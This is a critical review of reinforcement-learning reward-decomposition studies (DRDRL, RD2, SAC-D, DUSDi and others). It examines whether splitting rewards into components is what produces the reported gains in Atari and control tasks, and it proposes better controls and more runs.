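One reviewer of Lin and colleagues' RD2 paper was "a little skeptical" because of its margin over Rainbow, and warned that tuning on a few Atari games can give results that don't carry over to the others. Lin and colleagues chose three of RD2's learning rates from six candidates each, which allows 216 combinations. If they tuned these rates on the games they report, the comparison is biased in RD2's favour.

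### Did the split cause the gain?

Both methods change more than the reward. DRDRL combines its channels by convolution, adds identity codes and trains with an extra loss term. RD2 adds a second update of the action values and networks that predict rewards. Any of these changes could affect how fast the agent learns, even if the split were meaningless.

A reviewer of Lin and colleagues' DRDRL paper asked how the method would do in a game with only one source of reward. After reading their reply, the reviewer wrote that the method seemed to improve performance there too, and asked them to investigate why. Because such a game has no separate sources of reward to find, an advantage there suggests that at least part of the gain comes from the changed network or training procedure.

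The same reviewer suggested that DRDRL might do better because smaller distributions are easier to learn. With two channels, each DRDRL channel predicts 25 probabilities per action, while Rainbow predicts 51. To test this, Lin and colleagues gave every channel 51. The agent did worse, and they took this, together with the effect of the separating term, as evidence that DRDRL's success doesn't come from easier distributions. But if the reviewer's explanation is right, the agent should do worse, because the change removes the small distributions. The test would have given evidence against the explanation if the agent had kept its advantage with 51 probabilities per channel.

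The other comparisons in that appendix remove the identity codes, the separating term or both. Lin and colleagues conclude that each of these matters, but a change in score doesn't show that they work by separating sharks from divers. A more direct control would force both channels to output the same distribution, which would keep the convolution and the small distributions but prevent any split by cause.

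RD2's ablation comes closer to such a control. Without the diversity loss, RD2 learned a trivial split that didn't help the agent learn faster, although the agent still had two channels and a reward predictor. This is the best evidence that the gain depends on a non-trivial split. It doesn't show that the split has to follow the causes of reward, because the experiment had no random split whose parts added up to the full reward. The version described as a random split dropped the loss that makes the parts add up, so it could have performed poorly because the total was wrong.

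A fixed, untrained network could produce a random split by assigning each state a share between 0 and 1 and dividing the observed reward accordingly. The two parts would always add up to the observed reward, and the channels would have different things to predict. If an agent with this split learned as fast as one with RD2's split, the benefit would come from the additional predictions.

RD2's training settings make its gain harder to explain. The learning rate for the second update, which uses the sub-rewards, is 10,000 times smaller than the rate for the ordinary update on the total. Lin and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, with which the learning rate largely determines the step size, so the sub-rewards had a weak direct influence on the action values. Yet good sub-rewards seemed to help a lot, and bad ones seemed to do serious harm. If the reward and value networks shared layers, learning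 to predict rewards could have improved the features that the values use, but the published algorithm lists the two networks' parameters separately.

### Learned sub-policies as actions

Grimm and Singh gave a new agent the learned sub-policies as its actions instead of joystick moves. They compared agents with 2, 3, 5 or 8 sub-policies to a DQN that chose joystick moves directly.

With the games' original rewards, the new agent's score in *Seaquest* and *Assault* rose faster than the DQN's but levelled off lower. In *Pacman*, an agent with three sub-policies did slightly better than the DQN, and more sub-policies didn't reliably help. Grimm and Singh also tried versions of the games that gave reward only in one part of the screen. In these versions, the new agent again learned faster in *Seaquest* and *Assault*, and its final score was competitive with the DQN's.

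The final score with the original rewards is lower because the agent's choice of moves is restricted. An agent with two sub-policies can choose between at most two moves in any state. If both sub-policies pick firing to the left, the agent can't go up for oxygen. More sub-policies give it more choices, which may be why scores in *Seaquest* and *Assault* generally rose with the number of sub-policies.

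Earlier training could also explain the faster start. The sub-policies have already learned to score, so an agent that picks among them at random plays better than one that moves the joystick at random. Grimm and Singh suggest this explanation too. It applies to any set of competent policies, including several ordinary agents trained on the total reward from different random seeds. Without a comparison to such a set, the curves show that earlier training helps, but not whether splitting the reward does.

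The new agent's faster start depends on much more training beforehand. Grimm and Singh trained each split for 10 million steps and chose the best of four, which took 40 million steps before the new agent began learning. With two channels, the rollouts add at least 32 times as many, for a total of about 1.3 billion. The DQN trained for 10 million. For one game, the earlier training takes far more steps than the faster start saves. The method could reduce total training only if many later tasks used the same sub-policies, and the experiments with restricted rewards cover one such task per game.

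Lin and colleagues concluded in 2019 that this approach had not used its split to produce better policies. That is fair for the original *Seaquest* and *Assault*, but results from the restricted games show that the sub-policies can be useful when the reward changes.

### When the correct components are known

Methods that are given the reward components are a useful comparison because their sub-rewards contain no errors. If a correct split brings little benefit with a given kind of network and task, a learned split can bring little benefit there either.

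MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with SAC-D, their version of soft actor-critic with supplied components, in eight simulated control tasks with ten runs each. The plain version did worse than soft actor-critic, and the corrected version did about as well or slightly better. The table calculation makes an effect near zero unsurprising, since all components read the same observations and the agent acts on their sum.

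Splitting can also harm learning, as the simulated ant shows. The ant seldom falls, so the memory of past steps contains few examples of an episode ending early. When one of these examples came up in training, the separate value predictions were badly wrong, and the large corrections destabilised the network. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the original algorithm may have suffered less because it predicts the total, in which positive and negative components partly cancel. Suppose two components are worth +5 and −4, and a network is typically off by a tenth of whatever it predicts. Independent errors of 0.5 and 0.4 combine to about 0.64, while a network that predicts the total of 1 is off by only 0.1.

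In a version of the task that never ended early, SAC-D came much closer to the original algorithm. It also did well in the standard task once a method called CAGrad reduced the weight of large, conflicting corrections. But CAGrad slows training, so an agent can learn from fewer game steps and still take longer to train. On a walking task, the original algorithm made 174 updates per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad 26.

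SAC-D with CAGrad clearly beat the original on the hardest walking task, which has obstacles. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that differences in computing speed had changed the data each agent collected, so they repeated the test with exactly one update per game step, and the advantage remained. They suggest that the extra predictions sometimes help the network learn better features, but make no strong claim about when this happens.

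Known components also helped speed up learning on the same task by letting people adjust the reward. The separate values showed that the predicted penalty for falling dominated the agent's early decisions, so it often stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues cut the penalty's weight to about 0.01 at first, then raised it gradually during training. The agent made significantly more forward progress early on. This gain came from a person reading the components and changing the reward, which would be harder with unnamed channels.

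The clearest benefit from splitting a known sum comes from a different kind of task. In work by Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, an agent first practises without any reward from the environment. Their method, DUSDi, gives it a skill made up of several settings, each of which should control one part of the state, such as a car's speed or its headlights. The training program computes an internal reward with one term per setting:

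$$r_i = \log q_i(z_i \mid s_i) - \lambda \log q_i'(z_i \mid s_{\neg i})$$

Here $z_i$ is the setting, $s_i$ is the part of the state it should control, and $s_{\neg i}$ is everything else. The networks $q_i$ and $q_i'$ predict the setting from the agent's effect on the state. The term is high when the setting is easy to predict from $s_i$ and hard to predict from $s_{\neg i}$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1.

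Hu and colleagues compared training one network on the sum of these terms with learning a separate value for each term. They measured how accurately $q_i$ predicted the settings, averaged over all settings. The two versions did about equally well in 2D Gunner, a simple game about collecting ammunition and shooting targets. Splitting the values helped considerably in Multi-Particle, where one controller moves ten agents that each use their own station, and in iGibson, a simulation of a household robot.

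They explain the gain partly by lower variance, since the sum of many terms fluctuates more than a single term. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent still has to add the channels together. If ten independent terms each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Each channel sees less noise than the sum, but if the channels' errors are independent and also of size 1, their combined error is again about 3.2. Separate channels help if each can learn that its term depends on only a few variables, such as one agent and its station, and ignore the others. This is largely true in Multi-Particle.

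These results are limited evidence about learned splits because Hu and colleagues' program computes every term, so no network has to infer the split from the total. They also used three runs per curve and measured the accuracy of guessing skills, not the score in a game. But the pattern agrees with van Seijen and colleagues' fruit experiment, in which each component depended on one of ten fruit locations. Splitting helped most when there were many components and each depended on few variables.

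The Atari experiments with DRDRL and RD2 are a less promising case because they use two or three channels, and the sources of reward all depend on the player's position and often on its survival. The large reported gains are therefore surprising, which makes the missing controls more important.

### Replications and a fairer comparison

A brief search in October 2026 found no independent replication of DRDRL's or RD2's learning curves. The closest outside evidence comes from R-Mask, which builds on RD2. After 10 million steps, R-Mask scored about 4% higher than an agent without decomposition in *Gopher* and about 14% higher in *MsPacman*, though its developers call the comparison rough.

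*Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) uses a hand-written rule to split the reward in six Atari games, including *Gopher* and *UpNDown*, following Zhang and colleagues' set-up. The rule assigns each reward to a component according to its size. In *AirRaid*, for example, rewards of 100, 75, 50 and 25 each go to a separate component, and in *Pong* lost points go to one component and won points to another. The agent chooses its actions using the sum of the component returns.

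These rules would make a better test possible, though they aren't a replication. Researchers could train agents with the same network and number of updates, each on one of five signals: the total alone, a hand-written split, a learned split, equal shares or a random split. The hand-written split would show how much a good decomposition can help in that game, and the random split how much of any improvement comes from having more to predict.

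Such a test would also need more than three runs per agent. R-Mask's best scores in *Gopher* had a reported spread of about 14% of their average. If individual runs vary that much, the difference between two agents' three-run averages has a standard error of about 11%, so a real gain of 10% would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. With twenty runs per agent, the standard error falls to about 4%.
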